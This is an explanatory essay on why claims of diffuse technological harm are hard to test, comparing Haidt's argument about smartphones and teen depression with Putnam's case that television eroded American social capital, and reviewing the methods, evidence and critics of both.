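# Social Capital Decline and Smartphone Harm: Why Claims of Diffuse Technological Damage Are Hard to Test

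## Diffuse harms and what a causal test requires

In the 1990s, the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that television had slowly damaged society as a whole. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes a similar argument about smartphones and social media. Researchers still dispute both arguments, and much of the dispute is about what evidence could settle them.

Putnam wrote in the magazine *The American Prospect* that Americans had been withdrawing from community life since the 1960s. They joined fewer clubs, went to fewer meetings and trusted one another less. He called what they were losing social capital, meaning the networks, trust and shared norms that let people act together. He considered many possible causes, including overwork, suburbs, divorce and the welfare state, and settled on television. In his account, few individuals changed much. The national averages fell because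 people who grew up after the Second World War, who were less civic than their elders from the start, gradually replaced them.

Haidt's argument concerns people born from about 1996 onwards, who went through puberty with a smartphone. He and his colleague Zachary Rausch restate it in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026). They argue that teenage social life moved onto social media in the early 2010s and that this contributed substantially to the rise in depression and anxiety that followed in many Western countries. Their most vocal critic, the psychologist Candice Odgers, thinks the studies instead suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently.

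### What makes a harm diffuse

A diffuse harm is damage made of small or slow effects spread over a population, with no clearly identifiable victims and few unexposed people to compare with. A car crash, by contrast, has a time, a place and a victim, and an engineer can inspect the brakes. A batch of poisoned food is harder to trace, but investigators can find it by asking people what they ate, since most people who fell ill ate it and most who stayed well did not. Investigators can't do the same for civic life, because they can't identify the people who would have joined the Elks club in 1974 if television had never existed.

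Some harms on social media are easy to identify. Victims of blackmail with sexual images know exactly what happened to them, and Haidt and Rausch class this as a direct harm, along with cyberbullying and contact with predators. The scientific dispute is mostly over what they call indirect harm, a gradual increase in anxiety or depression. They argue that people can perceive even this for themselves, much as they learn which foods set off an allergy, because some effects show up within minutes and users get many chances to notice them. That seems fair for a bad mood after an hour of scrolling. It is much less convincing for changes that affect everyone at the same time, because a teenager who has never known a lunch break without phones can't tell from experience how phones have changed it.

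Unexposed people are also scarce. The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) cites a survey by the regulator Ofcom in which 96% of British 12–15-year-olds had their own smartphone. The remaining 4% probably differ from the rest in their parents, income or health, so they are a poor guide to what the others would have been like without one.

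The exposure is also hard to define. Amy Orben and her co-authors on the UK government study compare social media with cigarettes and cars. Cigarettes have a chemical dose, and a given model of car stays the same long enough for safety tests to accumulate. But an hour on Instagram might consist of messages to a friend or videos about self-harm, and the app may work differently a few months later. Most research still measures hours, so averaging can hide an effect confined to one kind of content.

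### Three questions that people run together

A sentence like "phones made teenagers depressed" contains three claims. The first is that teenagers became more depressed, not just more willing to say so. The second is that using the technology harms its users. This is the individual harm question, and Haidt and Rausch call their version of it the "product safety question". The third is that the spread of the technology caused the change across the population, which they call the "historical trends question".

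Confusing historical trends with harms to individuals has consequences outside universities. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the US Senate that a National Academies of Sciences report did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent mental health at the population level. Haidt and Rausch point out that his statement was about historical trends, and that the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals.

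A technology or habit can harm individuals without contributing to a national trend. Putnam once suggested that moving house loosens people's community ties, but he dropped the theory as an explanation for civic decline after checking census data. About 20% of Americans moved each year in the 1950s, compared with about 17% in the 1990s. Moving may well cut people off from their neighbours, but because it became slightly less common, it cannot explain why the country became less civic.

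Even where exposure did grow, its effect may be too small to explain the whole trend. Suppose that 10% of teenagers were depressed before a platform arrived, that heavy use doubles a person's risk, and that a quarter of teenagers become heavy users. The national rate rises to 12.5% (three quarters of teenagers at 10% and one quarter at 20%). If surveys show a rise to 20%, heavy use accounts for 2.5 of the 10 extra points. The platform would be dangerous but a fairly minor cause of the trend, unless it also harmed light users and non-users, an effect researchers call spillover.

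Haidt and Rausch argue from the individual question to the historical one. By their estimate, social media harms more than ten million American adolescents a year, and they think harm on that scale ought to show up in national averages. They accept that this makes their answer on trends more plausible but doesn't prove it. They also ask readers to apply the standard of a civil court, "the preponderance of the evidence", which requires only that a claim is probably right, because they think making children wait until 16 for an account would have few downsides. That is a reasonable argument about policy, but it doesn't make the historical claim more likely to be true.

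### Looking for the girl who never logged on

Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl spends five hours a day on social media and has become depressed. If social media caused her depression, she would not have become depressed over the same years without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) use the usual name for this difficulty, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and apply it to societies as well as people. For example, nobody can observe how the United States would have changed without smartphones. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the missing case, and their methods differ mainly in how they choose it.

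The easiest substitute is a cheerful classmate who hardly uses social media. But perhaps our girl's parents are divorcing, which has left her unhappy and alone with her phone most evenings. The divorce is then a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and the two girls would have differed in mood even if social media had no effect. Researchers can adjust for a confounder only if they have measured it. If they know which girls' parents divorced, for instance, they can compare those girls only with each other.

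Or the depression may have come first, which would be reverse causation. She may have fallen out with her friends, felt low and gone online for company. Following both girls for a few years helps, because it shows whether the low mood or the heavy use came first. But it doesn't remove the confounding, because the divorce could have increased her screen time in spring and lowered her mood only by autumn.

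A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers recruit a thousand girls like her and toss a coin for each one, and those who get heads give up social media for a while. The toss has no connection with divorce or earlier unhappiness, so the two groups will be alike on average, and a later difference in mood estimates the average effect of giving up. This still depends on assumptions. If the unhappiest girls drop out of the quitting group, for example, the groups are no longer alike. A trial also measures only the effect of the change the researchers made. In published trials, people typically quit for a few weeks, after years of use, while their friends carry on. Haidt's thesis is about nearly all teenagers joining and staying for years. Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that the trials therefore provide little evidence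 for or against the thesis.

Researchers are not going to randomly assign technology use for an entire adolescence, but they can use natural experiments, which rely on variation they did not create. Suppose fast broadband reached the girl's town in 2008 and a similar town nearby in 2011. Between 2008 and 2010, the average depression score rose from 20 to 26 in her town and from 20 to 23 in the other. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts one rise from the other and attributes the remaining 3 points to broadband. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both towns equally, such as a recession. It assumes that scores in both towns would have changed by the same amount without broadband. That assumption fails if, say, the cable company started with towns where a large employer was also changing family life. Economists have used Facebook's staggered arrival at American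 colleges in this way. The second town can serve as a comparison for only three years, until it gets broadband too.

### When a small effect is small

Each side in the smartphone debate can describe the same result as tiny or as alarming, depending on the unit.

The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the difference among people in one measure goes along with differences in the other. An *r* of 0.1 explains only 1% of the variance, but it can also be expressed as a difference between groups. If exposure is a simple yes or no and half of all teenagers are exposed, an *r* of 0.1 means that the two groups' averages differ by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD, the typical spread of scores in a population). On a wellbeing scale with an SD of 7 points, that is 1.4 points.

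Variance explained also shrinks as exposure becomes universal. If the gap stays at 0.2 SD while the exposed share grows from 50% to 95%, *r* falls to about 0.04 and the variance explained to about a fifth of 1%. At 100% the variance explained is zero, though each exposed person is just as badly off as before. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) explained that when everyone in a population has the same exposure, studies that compare individuals will miss the cause and detect only what makes some people more susceptible to it.

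Smoking shows how misleading the percentage of variance explained can be, even when exposure varies a good deal. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot reports in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variance in lung cancer deaths among a large group of British civil servants. Yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers never die of lung cancer, so knowing that a man smokes is a poor guide to whether he will. This is a good reason not to dismiss a cause because it explains 1% of the variance, but many weak correlations reflect only weak effects, so a given 1% need not have a cause like smoking behind it.

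Epidemiologists often prefer the risk ratio, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If 20% of heavy users and 10% of light users are depressed, the ratio is 2. Haidt and Rausch calculate a ratio of 2.65 for 14-year-old British girls, comparing those on social media for more than five hours a day with those on it for less than one. The ratio is large partly because it compares only the two extremes. Confounding and reverse causation can inflate a risk ratio just as they can inflate a correlation.

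A small shift in an average can substantially change how many people fall past a clinical threshold. Haidt and Rausch use a wellbeing scale with a mean near 51 and an SD near 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. They take the average benefit in trials of reduced use to be 0.22 SD, or about 1.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, raising everyone's score by that amount reduces the share below 41 from roughly 7.7% to 5.0%, a fall of about a third. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are more doubtful. People close to the threshold would have to gain as much as everyone else, and a benefit measured over a few weeks in trial volunteers would have to hold for a whole country.

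### Saying in advance what would count against a claim

A claim is falsifiable if the people making it can say beforehand which result would count against it. People who claim diffuse harms can easily avoid specifying such a result, because they can plausibly explain away almost any finding that fails to support their claim.

Putnam set conditions that a suspected cause of civic decline could fail. It had to be correlated with low engagement, even after controlling for things like age. It had to have changed in the right direction over the period, and it could not simply be a result of people disengaging. Moving house failed because it had not become more common. Putnam had once guessed that two-career families might be the most important single factor, but he downgraded the idea to "not proven" after finding that working women belonged to slightly more groups than housewives did. Even passing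 every test would not prove that a factor was a cause, since an unmeasured confounder could explain the link.

Haidt and Rausch also make a prediction that could fail. They expect population measures of adolescent mental health to improve substantially if adolescents in general use social media much less. This would be a better test if they specified how large the improvement should be and when it should appear. They also think that heavy use during puberty may have lasting effects, so if a country restricted social media and its current teenagers did not improve, they could argue that the benefits would appear in the next cohort. They might be right, but they would need to say so before the results arrive.

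Weak results from short trials raise the same issue. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing the language app Duolingo by making long-time users stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly drop, but it would be silly to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. The analogy is good, but anyone who uses it to dismiss a trial's weak results should propose a different test. Felton suggests a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole groups, such as school years, instead of individuals. If the harm comes largely from everyone being online together, the benefit should be clearly larger when a whole group gives up social media than when one member does. If it were no larger, that would seriously weaken this defence of the thesis.

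Sceptics have to meet the same standard. Someone who blames the economy for teenage depression is also making a historical claim, and should be able to show that conditions got worse in the right years and in the countries where depression rose.

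## Putnam's case for civic decline and the role of television

Putnam reported civic decline in a short article called "Bowling Alone" in January 1995. That December he made the case against television in a lecture, *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (1995), though he said the evidence was "not yet enough to convict". The book *Bowling Alone* followed in 2000. Its title refers to a pattern he described in *Civic Disengagement in Contemporary America*, a 1999 lecture at the London School of Economics. The share of Americans who bowled had risen by about 10% in a decade or so, but bowling in leagues had fallen by 40%.

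### What he means by social capital

Putnam calls networks, norms and trust "social capital" by analogy with physical capital, such as a screwdriver, and human capital, such as a college education. Both make their owner more productive, and Putnam thinks that knowing people does too.

Social capital is different from political activity. A bowling league can build social capital without having any political purpose. At any moment, eight of the ten players are sitting on a bench talking, sometimes about the local schools. Someone who posts a cheque to a campaign takes part in politics but creates no social capital, because the donor meets nobody.

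Some of the benefit of social capital goes to people who did nothing to create it. If neighbours watch one another's houses and burglaries fall, a resident who travels all week and knows nobody is safer too. Putnam particularly values generalised reciprocity, which means helping someone without expecting that person to return the favour, confident that somebody else will help later. A volunteer fire department in Oregon jokingly advertised its fund-raiser with the slogan "Come to our breakfast, we'll come to your fire", though the firefighters would come whether or not people attended.

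Social capital can also serve bad ends. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, relied on a network of loyal friends. Putnam therefore distinguishes bonding social capital, which ties similar people together, from bridging social capital, which connects people across social divisions. He found no national data tracking the two separately, so he mostly counts an exclusive country club and a mixed youth group in the same way.

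Putnam's reasons for worrying about the loss began with research in Italy, where regions with more choral societies and football clubs had better governments. In the 1999 lecture, he said that the societies had come before the regions' wealth and helped produce it. He also said that joining one group halves a person's chance of dying in the next year, after controls for age, smoking, exercise and blood chemistry. That is a very large effect to infer from observational studies, because people in failing health find it harder to join groups and researchers can adjust only for the illness they have measured. In 2005, Putnam wrote in The American Prospect that it was too early for a final verdict on whether social capital causes the benefits he had claimed for it.

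### The evidence of decline

Nobody measured social capital in 1960, so Putnam had to piece the trend together from records that people had kept for other reasons. He compares this to reconstructing past temperatures from tree rings, polar ice and old naval records. Each source is flawed, but if independent sources agree, the conclusion is safer. These were the main ones in 1995:

| Source | Change | Main weakness |
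|---|---|---|
| Membership records of parent–teacher associations, the Elks, the Red Cross, unions, bowling leagues and others | Down roughly 25–50% over two to three decades | May miss newer organisations |
| Time diaries from 1965, 1975 and 1985 | Informal socialising down by perhaps a quarter, time in clubs and organisations by roughly half | Small samples, not fully comparable |
| General Social Survey, a national survey that began in 1972 | Group memberships down by about a quarter since 1974, trust in other people by about a third since 1972 | Starts a decade or so after the supposed turning point |

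The survey figures in the last row roughly show the fall among people with the same amount of schooling. Educated Americans join more groups and trust people more, and the share of adults with more than 12 years of education rose from 28% to 50% over the period. Putnam calculated that this alone should have raised social capital by 15–20%. Instead, average memberships fell by about 15–20% and trust by 20–25%. So Americans did withdraw, but the larger figures in the last row also include the rise he expected but that never came. He was wrong to expect that rise if a degree made people civic partly because few people had one.

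Critics objected that Putnam was counting old-fashioned clubs, and that people might have moved to new ones. By 1999 he had better answers, based partly on the percentage of eligible people who belonged to clubs with long records, such as the share of Catholic men in the Knights of Columbus. In most groups this percentage roughly doubled between 1945 and 1960, stalled in the 1960s and then fell. Club secretaries were slow to notice because they counted members and not the people who could have joined. The American Medical Association more than doubled its membership after 1945, but the percentage of doctors who belonged began falling in 1961.

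Putnam also found two large surveys that asked about people's activities without limiting them to particular clubs. The polling firm Roper questioned about 415,000 people over 25 years. Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, the share who had served as an officer of any club fell by about 40%. Activities people can do alone, such as signing a petition, declined by only 10–15%. The advertising firm DDB had asked 3,000–4,000 people a year about their habits since 1975. Over the next quarter-century, the average number of club meetings attended fell from twelve a year to five, and picnics fell from four to two. Married people ate dinner with their families nearly a third less often.

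People are bad at remembering how many picnics they went on last year, but they were presumably just as bad at it in 1975, so poor memory would not produce a steady fall. These surveys are much harder to dismiss than the Elks' membership rolls. But they are still weak evidence about kinds of contact that nobody thought to ask about, and much of the later argument over the decline is about those.

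### Ruling out the other suspects

Putnam applied four tests to each suspected cause of civic decline. The factor had to correlate with engagement, the correlation had to survive controls, the factor had to have changed in the right direction at the right time, and it could not itself be a result of the decline.

Overwork and big government both failed the first test as explanations for the decline. In the General Social Survey, employed people belonged to slightly more groups than people without jobs, and those who worked longer hours were more engaged. American states with high welfare spending had no less social capital than states that spent little, and across 19 rich countries social capital was, if anything, positively correlated with the size of government.

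Other factors correlated with engagement but could not explain its decline. Moving house was one, but Americans had become slightly less likely to move. Poorer people were less engaged, but engagement fell at least as fast among the affluent. The evidence also did not support some observers' suspicion that white Americans had left community groups to avoid desegregation. Whites who favoured segregation dropped out no faster than other whites, and in the 1980s black Americans withdrew faster than whites did.

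The decline in marriage was a stronger candidate explanation for the drop in group membership. Married people belonged to about 15–25% more groups than comparable single people, and the unmarried share of adults rose from 28% to 48% between 1974 and 1994. Putnam called this a significant but modest part of the explanation. If married people belong to 20% more groups, a shift of that size lowers average membership by only 3 or 4%.

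Much of this reasoning relies on the fact that engagement fell by similar amounts among men and women, rich and poor, and residents of cities, suburbs and small towns. If long hours were the cause, Putnam reasoned, the fall should be steepest among people who work long hours. That inference is sensible if each person's circumstances affect only that person, but members of a club depend on one another. If the women who used to run the parent–teacher association took paid jobs, the association might fold, and the housewives who attended it would lose it as well. The fall would then look uniform even though women's employment had caused it. Putnam recognised in 1999 that small individual withdrawals multiply in this way, but he did not ask whether this weakened his case for ruling out other causes. He also did not show in the 1995 lecture that light viewers of television had withdrawn more slowly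 than heavy ones, which is the same kind of comparison he had used to test overwork.

### The long civic generation

The one exception to the uniform pattern was age. Older Americans joined more groups, trusted people more and voted more often. The survey had been running long enough for Putnam to follow people born in the same years, such as Americans born in 1947, who were 25 when it started and 47 in 1994. In this cohort and others, engagement more often fell than rose as people got older. This counted against Putnam's initial belief that people become more civic as they age and settle down.

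Putnam concluded that civic engagement depended mainly on when people were born. He called Americans born between about 1910 and 1940 the "long civic generation". After adjusting for education, people born in the 1920s belonged to about 1.9 groups on average, and those born in the late 1960s to about 1.1. Between 50% and 60% of the older group trusted other people, compared with 25% of the younger. Engagement also fell by a smaller amount among people of all ages in the 1980s.

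Generational replacement can substantially lower average group membership even if nobody leaves a group. People born after 1946 made up 24% of adults in 1974 and 60% in 1994. If each of them belonged to 1.1 groups and each older adult to 1.9, the average would have fallen from about 1.71 to 1.42, or 17%. This overstates the effect because it assigns everyone one of the two extreme values. But with education held constant, the actual decline was about 25%, so replacement could plausibly account for a large part of it.

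Putnam argued that generational replacement also put the cause of the decline earlier. If people who grew up after the war were less civic from the start, whatever made them so was at work in the 1940s and 1950s, even though clubs began to empty only in the 1960s. The delay arose because a generation takes decades to become a majority of adults, and because the post-war expansion of colleges raised engagement in the meantime. The earlier date ruled out several of the remaining explanations. Divorce rates fell after 1945 and rose most sharply in the 1970s, when the children of the 1940s and 1950s had already left home, and the upheavals of the 1960s also came too late to be the cause.

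### Why television

Television spread quickly, and at about the right time to explain the decline in civic engagement. Barely 10% of American homes had a set in 1950, and 90% had one by 1959. Viewing per person then grew by another 17–20% in the 1960s and 7–8% in the 1970s. By the 1990s, on a conservative estimate, Americans watched about three hours a day, or 40% of their free time. However, the timing does not quite match the birth cohorts, because engagement starts to fall with people born in the early 1930s, who were around 20 when television began to spread. There is also a separate dispute over whether a cohort pattern can identify a single cause.

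Television viewing also passed Putnam's first two tests. After controls for education, income, age, race, place, work and gender, people who watched more belonged to fewer groups and trusted others less. Newspaper reading showed the opposite pattern. People who read newspapers more than average and watched television less than average belonged to 76% more groups than people who did the reverse. *Who killed civic America?* (1996), a version of the lecture published in the magazine Prospect, added that differences in viewing accounted for some of the gap in engagement between more and less educated people. By 1999 Putnam had found an even stronger predictor, which was whether people agreed that television was their "primary form of entertainment". About half of Americans agreed, and people's answers predicted their civic involvement better than their education did.

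The simplest way television could cause civic decline is by taking up time. People who do more of one leisure activity usually do more of others, so those who listen to a lot of classical music are also more likely to go to baseball games. Television was the main exception, and seemed to keep people at home. Putnam cites a study of three Canadian towns in which community activities declined after television arrived. He also thought heavy viewing might make people more pessimistic about human nature, since heavy viewers overestimate crime. Television might also shape children, who watched about 40 hours a week. He was less sure of these two effects, because suspicious or troubled people might choose to watch more.

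Putnam's own data weaken the argument that television took time away from civic life. People who worked long hours watched almost 30% less television than everyone else but spent just as much time on organisations. This suggests that keen members, at least, gave up television before meetings when they were short of time. Television may have mattered more for people who were undecided about going out.

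Television never clearly passed Putnam's fourth test, which asks whether a proposed cause of civic disengagement could instead be its result. People who don't want to join groups may watch television because they are at home anyway, and in 1999 Putnam accepted that causation probably ran both ways. He also limited his claim to entertainment television, because people who watch the news tend to be older and more civically engaged.

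### How much he blamed on television

In 1995 Putnam estimated that the growth in television viewing might directly account for between a quarter and a half of the fall in social capital. Such an estimate is made by multiplying the difference in engagement associated with each extra hour of viewing by the increase in viewing hours. As an invented example, if each extra daily hour is associated with 0.1 fewer memberships and average viewing rose by 1.5 hours a day, the predicted fall is 0.15 memberships. If memberships actually fell by 0.45, television's share of the fall is a third.

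The calculation treats the whole correlation as an effect of television. If half of that correlation exists because unsociable people watch more television, television's share also drops by half. The result therefore depends on the answer to the fourth test, which Putnam didn't have.

In the 1999 lecture, Putnam attributed about half of civic decline to generational replacement, a third to television, and about 10% each to urban sprawl and to changes in work, chiefly two-career families. In the book, he reduced television's share to about a quarter and kept the others much the same. He estimated that the shares for television and generational replacement overlap by 10 to 15 percentage points, since television might be one reason younger generations were less civic. He offered all of these figures as rough estimates.

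Putnam attributed two of the smaller shares of the decline to causes he had earlier ruled out or left unproven. In 1995 he had ruled out suburbanisation in itself. By 1999 he had found that every ten extra minutes of commuting was associated with about 10% less of almost every social activity. This included church, which most people attend on days when they don't commute, so he inferred that sprawl not only used up time but also separated the places where people lived, worked and shopped, and weakened their sense of belonging to any of them.

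### What he changed later

Putnam still believes that civic life has declined, but he has revised his account of the causes. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he told a symposium that bowling league membership had fallen by "roughly 95%" in half a century, and that he still called disconnection the country's core problem. In 2005 he complained that many readers thought he blamed television for everything, but he also said he had overlooked growing inequality, growing diversity and the decay of organisations that mobilise people.

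In a preface to the 2020 edition of *Bowling Alone*, Putnam reviewed his original claims. Organisational membership, churchgoing and trust had continued to fall, while volunteering had shown little consistent change. He now judged his claim about informal social ties "not proven", the same verdict he had once given on the role of working women in the decline. He also conceded that generational change, to which he had attributed half the decline, was "not so much a substantive cause as an accounting mechanism". Generational change identifies which people were less civic without explaining why.

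Putnam's account changed most when he looked at a longer period. In *The Upswing* (2020), written with Shaylyn Romney Garrett, he followed social capital over about 125 years. It was nearly as low at the start of the twentieth century as it is today, rose until the mid-1960s and then fell. He had already reported much of this rise for club membership in 1999, but he was surprised that income equality, political cooperation and a communitarian culture had risen and fallen at almost the same times. He now explains the decline through the interplay of all four trends.

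Television can't explain the first half of that curve, and it isn't obviously connected to the rise and fall of income equality. It could still have contributed to the civic decline after the 1960s. But the longer history doesn't provide a better-tested explanation, because any four trends that each rise and fall once and peak at about the same time will match closely, whether or not one of them causes the others.

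## The case against Putnam: changed forms and other causes

Putnam's critics generally accept that the Elks and the bowling leagues shrank. Some deny that this amounted to a general decline, because Americans may have moved to groups and activities he didn't count. Others accept the decline but doubt that television and generational change explain it. A few think "social capital" is too vague to test.

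### Did civic life move elsewhere?

The political scientist Everett Carll Ladd (1999) argued in *Counting Our Social Capital* that civic life was "churning" rather than declining. The Boy Scouts had shrunk, but the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had grown, and a new youth soccer organisation had more than two million players and many adult volunteers.

Ladd's best example was the parent–teacher association (PTA). Its national membership fell from 12 million in 1960 to 7 million in the late 1990s, and Putnam took this as a sign that parents were withdrawing. But Reason's *Polling Alone* (1999), a review of Ladd's book, explains that many local groups had left the national body, usually to keep more of their dues. Another review, Philanthropy Roundtable's *Bowling Together*, gives the polling figures Ladd relied on. Between 1983 and 1994, attendance at PTA-like groups rose from 36% to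 49%, and attendance at school board meetings rose from 16% to 27%.

The dates weaken this evidence. PTA membership stopped falling in about 1982, so the polls start just after the decline ended. They suggest that parents became more involved during the 1980s, but not that involvement returned to its 1960 level.

Putnam also had figures that didn't depend on who ran the meeting. In the Roper surveys, the share of adults who had attended any public meeting on town or school affairs fell by 35% between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Roper surveyed all adults, and fewer of them had children at home, but that probably explains only part of the decline. The US Senate's Social Capital Project reports in *What We Do Together* that the share of families with children fell by only a quarter over a much longer period, from 56% in 1970 to 42% in 2016.

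The sociologist Pamela Paxton tested whether social capital had generally declined by measuring its parts separately, using the General Social Survey for 1975–94. Ohio State University's *Americans Trust Each Other Less, But Still Trust Institutions* (1999) summarises her results. Trust in other people fell by about 10%. Trust in institutions dropped after scandals but recovered. For example, trust in organised religion fell in 1988, the year after a scandal involving the television evangelist Jim Bakker, and then rebounded. Paxton found no decline in group memberships or in evenings spent with friends and neighbours.

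Putnam had used the same survey and found a large fall in memberships. Much of the disagreement is about education. Stolle and Hooghe's (2004) review of the debate, *Inaccurate, Exceptional, One-Sided or Irrelevant?*, reports that the average number of memberships fell from 1.77 in 1975 to 1.61 in 1994, a drop of 9%. After Putnam adjusted for rising education, the drop was about a quarter.

The political scientist Norman Nie and his colleagues reject the reasoning behind Putnam's adjustment for education. They argue that education helps people become politically engaged by ranking them above others, and that the number of good seats in the "political theatre" is fixed, so nobody gains an advantage if everyone gets a degree. Stolle and Hooghe answer that this may be true of school boards, which have limited places, but the number of bowling leagues has no limit. Some adjustment for education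 therefore seems fair, though perhaps a smaller one than Putnam made.

### Surveys that disagree

In *Understanding the American Decline in Social Capital, 1952-1998*, the economists Costa and Kahn (2002) assembled ten data sets to see whether the decline appeared in all of them. They concentrated on people aged 25 to 54. The table shows some of their results alongside a poll that Ladd cited.

| Activity | Evidence of decline | Evidence of stability or growth |
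|---|---|---|
| Volunteering in the past year | 29% to 26%, 1974–89 (Census Bureau) | 44% to 58%, 1984–97 (Washington Post–ABC poll of all adults) |
| Belonging to a group | Any group: 77% to 72%, 1974–94 | Professional groups: 15% to 23%, 1974–94 |
| Seeing friends | Visiting or at a party on a given day: 41% to 27%, 1965–85 | Regular social evenings with friends or relatives: no decline, 1974–98 |
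| Entertaining at home at least 12 times a year (married people) | 41% to 20%, 1975–98 | None |

Estimates of volunteering depend heavily on the survey. In about 1990, the polling firm Gallup found that 54% of adults had volunteered in the past year, while the Census Bureau found 20%. The two surveys asked different questions, and about 95% of people answered the Census Bureau's but only about 20% answered Gallup's. People who agree to a long interview are probably also more willing to volunteer. Neither figure is obviously right, but comparing an early figure from one survey with a late figure from the other could produce almost any trend.

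Changes in response rates can distort a trend within a single survey too. In the National Election Studies, the response rate fell from 80% in the 1960s to about 60% in 2000. If the people who stopped answering were less civic, as Stolle and Hooghe suspect, the later surveys overstate participation and so understate the decline. Costa and Kahn point out that response rates in the General Social Survey rose, which would exaggerate the decline there.

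Even the choice of cut-off affects how large a decline appears. Putnam was alarmed that the family dinner was disappearing. In the DDB surveys, the share of married people who "definitely" agreed that their whole family usually ate together fell from 44% in 1977 to 26% in 1998. But AEI's *Family Dinners Offer a Silver Lining in a Bleak Social Capital Landscape* reports that the share who agreed at all fell only from roughly 80% to 70% between 1975 and 2005. Many people had apparently moved from strong to mild agreement, which could mean that they missed one dinner a week or four.

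### Activities nobody counted

Some critics think the surveys missed new kinds of participation. People boycott companies, forward petitions and join protests without joining an organisation. In October 1996 about 300,000 Belgians, 3% of the population, marched to protest police failures over the abduction and murder of children. Two years later the committee that organised the march had almost no members left. Stolle and Hooghe also mention suburban mothers who take turns driving one another's children to school. This involves trust and reciprocity, but a survey about clubs won't record it.

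These examples show that such activities exist, but not that they have grown enough to replace the clubs. Some are probably not new, since mothers presumably shared the school run in 1955 too. Stolle and Hooghe acknowledge that researchers had little systematic data on informal activities. Without an earlier measurement, nobody can tell whether these activities replaced anything.

Putnam also thought that many of the newer groups were poor substitutes. He compared the bond between two Sierra Club members to the bond between two Red Sox fans, since most members only paid their dues. Ladd replied that local environmental groups held hikes, clean-ups and meetings almost daily. Both could be right, because a few active members can run a busy programme while most members never attend. Putnam rejected the idea that Americans had merely swapped clubs for casual company, since going out to bars and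 nightclubs had fallen by about 30%, even though there were more single people.

In The American Prospect, the historian Michael Schudson objected that Putnam measured everyone against the unusual generation that came of age around the Second World War. Putnam agreed that this generation was unusual but did not think Americans should therefore be content with less civic engagement. Engagement fell after 1960 whichever baseline is used, but the baseline affects whether that fall needs a special cause, such as a new technology, or was partly a return to normal.

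### Did something other than television cause the decline?

Theda Skocpol, a Harvard sociologist and political scientist, accepted that younger Americans had stopped joining the old federations, but she blamed educated professionals like herself. In *Unsolved Mysteries*, published in The American Prospect in 1996, she argued that these professionals had left groups such as the PTA and the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, where they had once met people from other classes. They now joined professional associations and sent cheques to lobbying groups in Washington. In her account, their departure left local chapters with fewer capable organisers and less political influence, so other people had less reason to stay.

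Skocpol also disputed that these groups grew spontaneously from local friendships. Elite women founded the PTA in 1897 as the National Congress of Mothers, and modelled it on the levels of American government. Members of such federations could influence legislation. The American Legion, for example, drafted the GI Bill, which paid for veterans to go to college, and its local posts campaigned for the bill. From the 1960s, politicians relied more on television advertising and consultants, while lobbying groups recruited members by post. The American Association of Retired Persons had about 35 million members by the 1990s, but only 5–10% took part in a local branch.

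In his reply in The American Prospect, Putnam called Skocpol's account plausible but unproven. He had met many committed local leaders, "spark plugs in an engine running out of fuel", who could not stop their members drifting away. He thought her account suited women's clubs and political parties better than bowling leagues, which had never depended much on professionals. He also objected that she hadn't explained why the elites left.

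Skocpol did not directly measure whether elites left before everyone else. Costa and Kahn's results support part of her account, because college-educated women joined more groups over the period, largely professional ones. But they found no overall difference in membership trends between college graduates and other people. Records from individual chapters would be a better test, because they would show whether chapters that lost their professional members shrank faster afterwards.

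### Inequality, diversity and women's work

Costa and Kahn offered a rival explanation, that inequality and diversity reduce participation because people prefer to associate with others like themselves. They first estimated how far participation had fallen among people of similar age, education, race and marital status. Then they added measures of inequality and diversity in each person's metropolitan area to see how much of the fall remained. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and 1 if one person earns everything. For men's wages, it rose from 0.27 in 1970 to 0.33 in 1990.

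Between 1974 and 1989, men's volunteering fell by 3.1 percentage points after controls. In Costa and Kahn's model, a rise of 0.05 in the Gini coefficient lowers volunteering by about 2.4 points. Inequality rose by roughly that much between the two surveys, so they attribute 77% of the men's decline to it. Women's volunteering fell by 6.3 points, and they attribute half of that to inequality. Group membership fell by about 10 points between the 1970s and the early 1990s. In their analysis, inequality explains 32% of that decline, and adding racial and birthplace diversity raises the share explained to 40%.

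Inequality and diversity explained none of the decline in socialising at home, which was generally larger among women. In 1985 a woman was about 25 percentage points less likely to visit friends or go to a party on a given day than a similar woman in 1965, compared with a difference of 13 points for men. Costa and Kahn suggest that women's growing commitment to careers played a part, but their evidence is mixed. Entertaining at home fell most among women with paid jobs, while visiting fell most among women without them.

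They estimated that television and generational replacement together could account for at most 22–60% of the decline, depending on the activity. They also noted that women's viewing had not risen since 1975. An increase in viewing therefore can't explain why women withdrew after that date, although the television they watched as children still might.

In calculating their percentages, Costa and Kahn treat a correlation as an effect, as Putnam did in his estimate for television. Cities with high inequality may have differed in other ways that discouraged volunteering. They tried to deal with this by using only the differences in inequality that followed from each city's mix of industries, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the DDB data, inequality predicted who volunteered but did not explain the change over time.

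Putnam's own tests don't rule out inequality either. Engagement fell among rich and poor alike, but it would also fall in both groups if living in an unequal city made all residents less willing to mix. Putnam also observed that engagement kept falling through booms and recessions, which is evidence against hard times as a cause but not against inequality, since inequality grew for most of the period.

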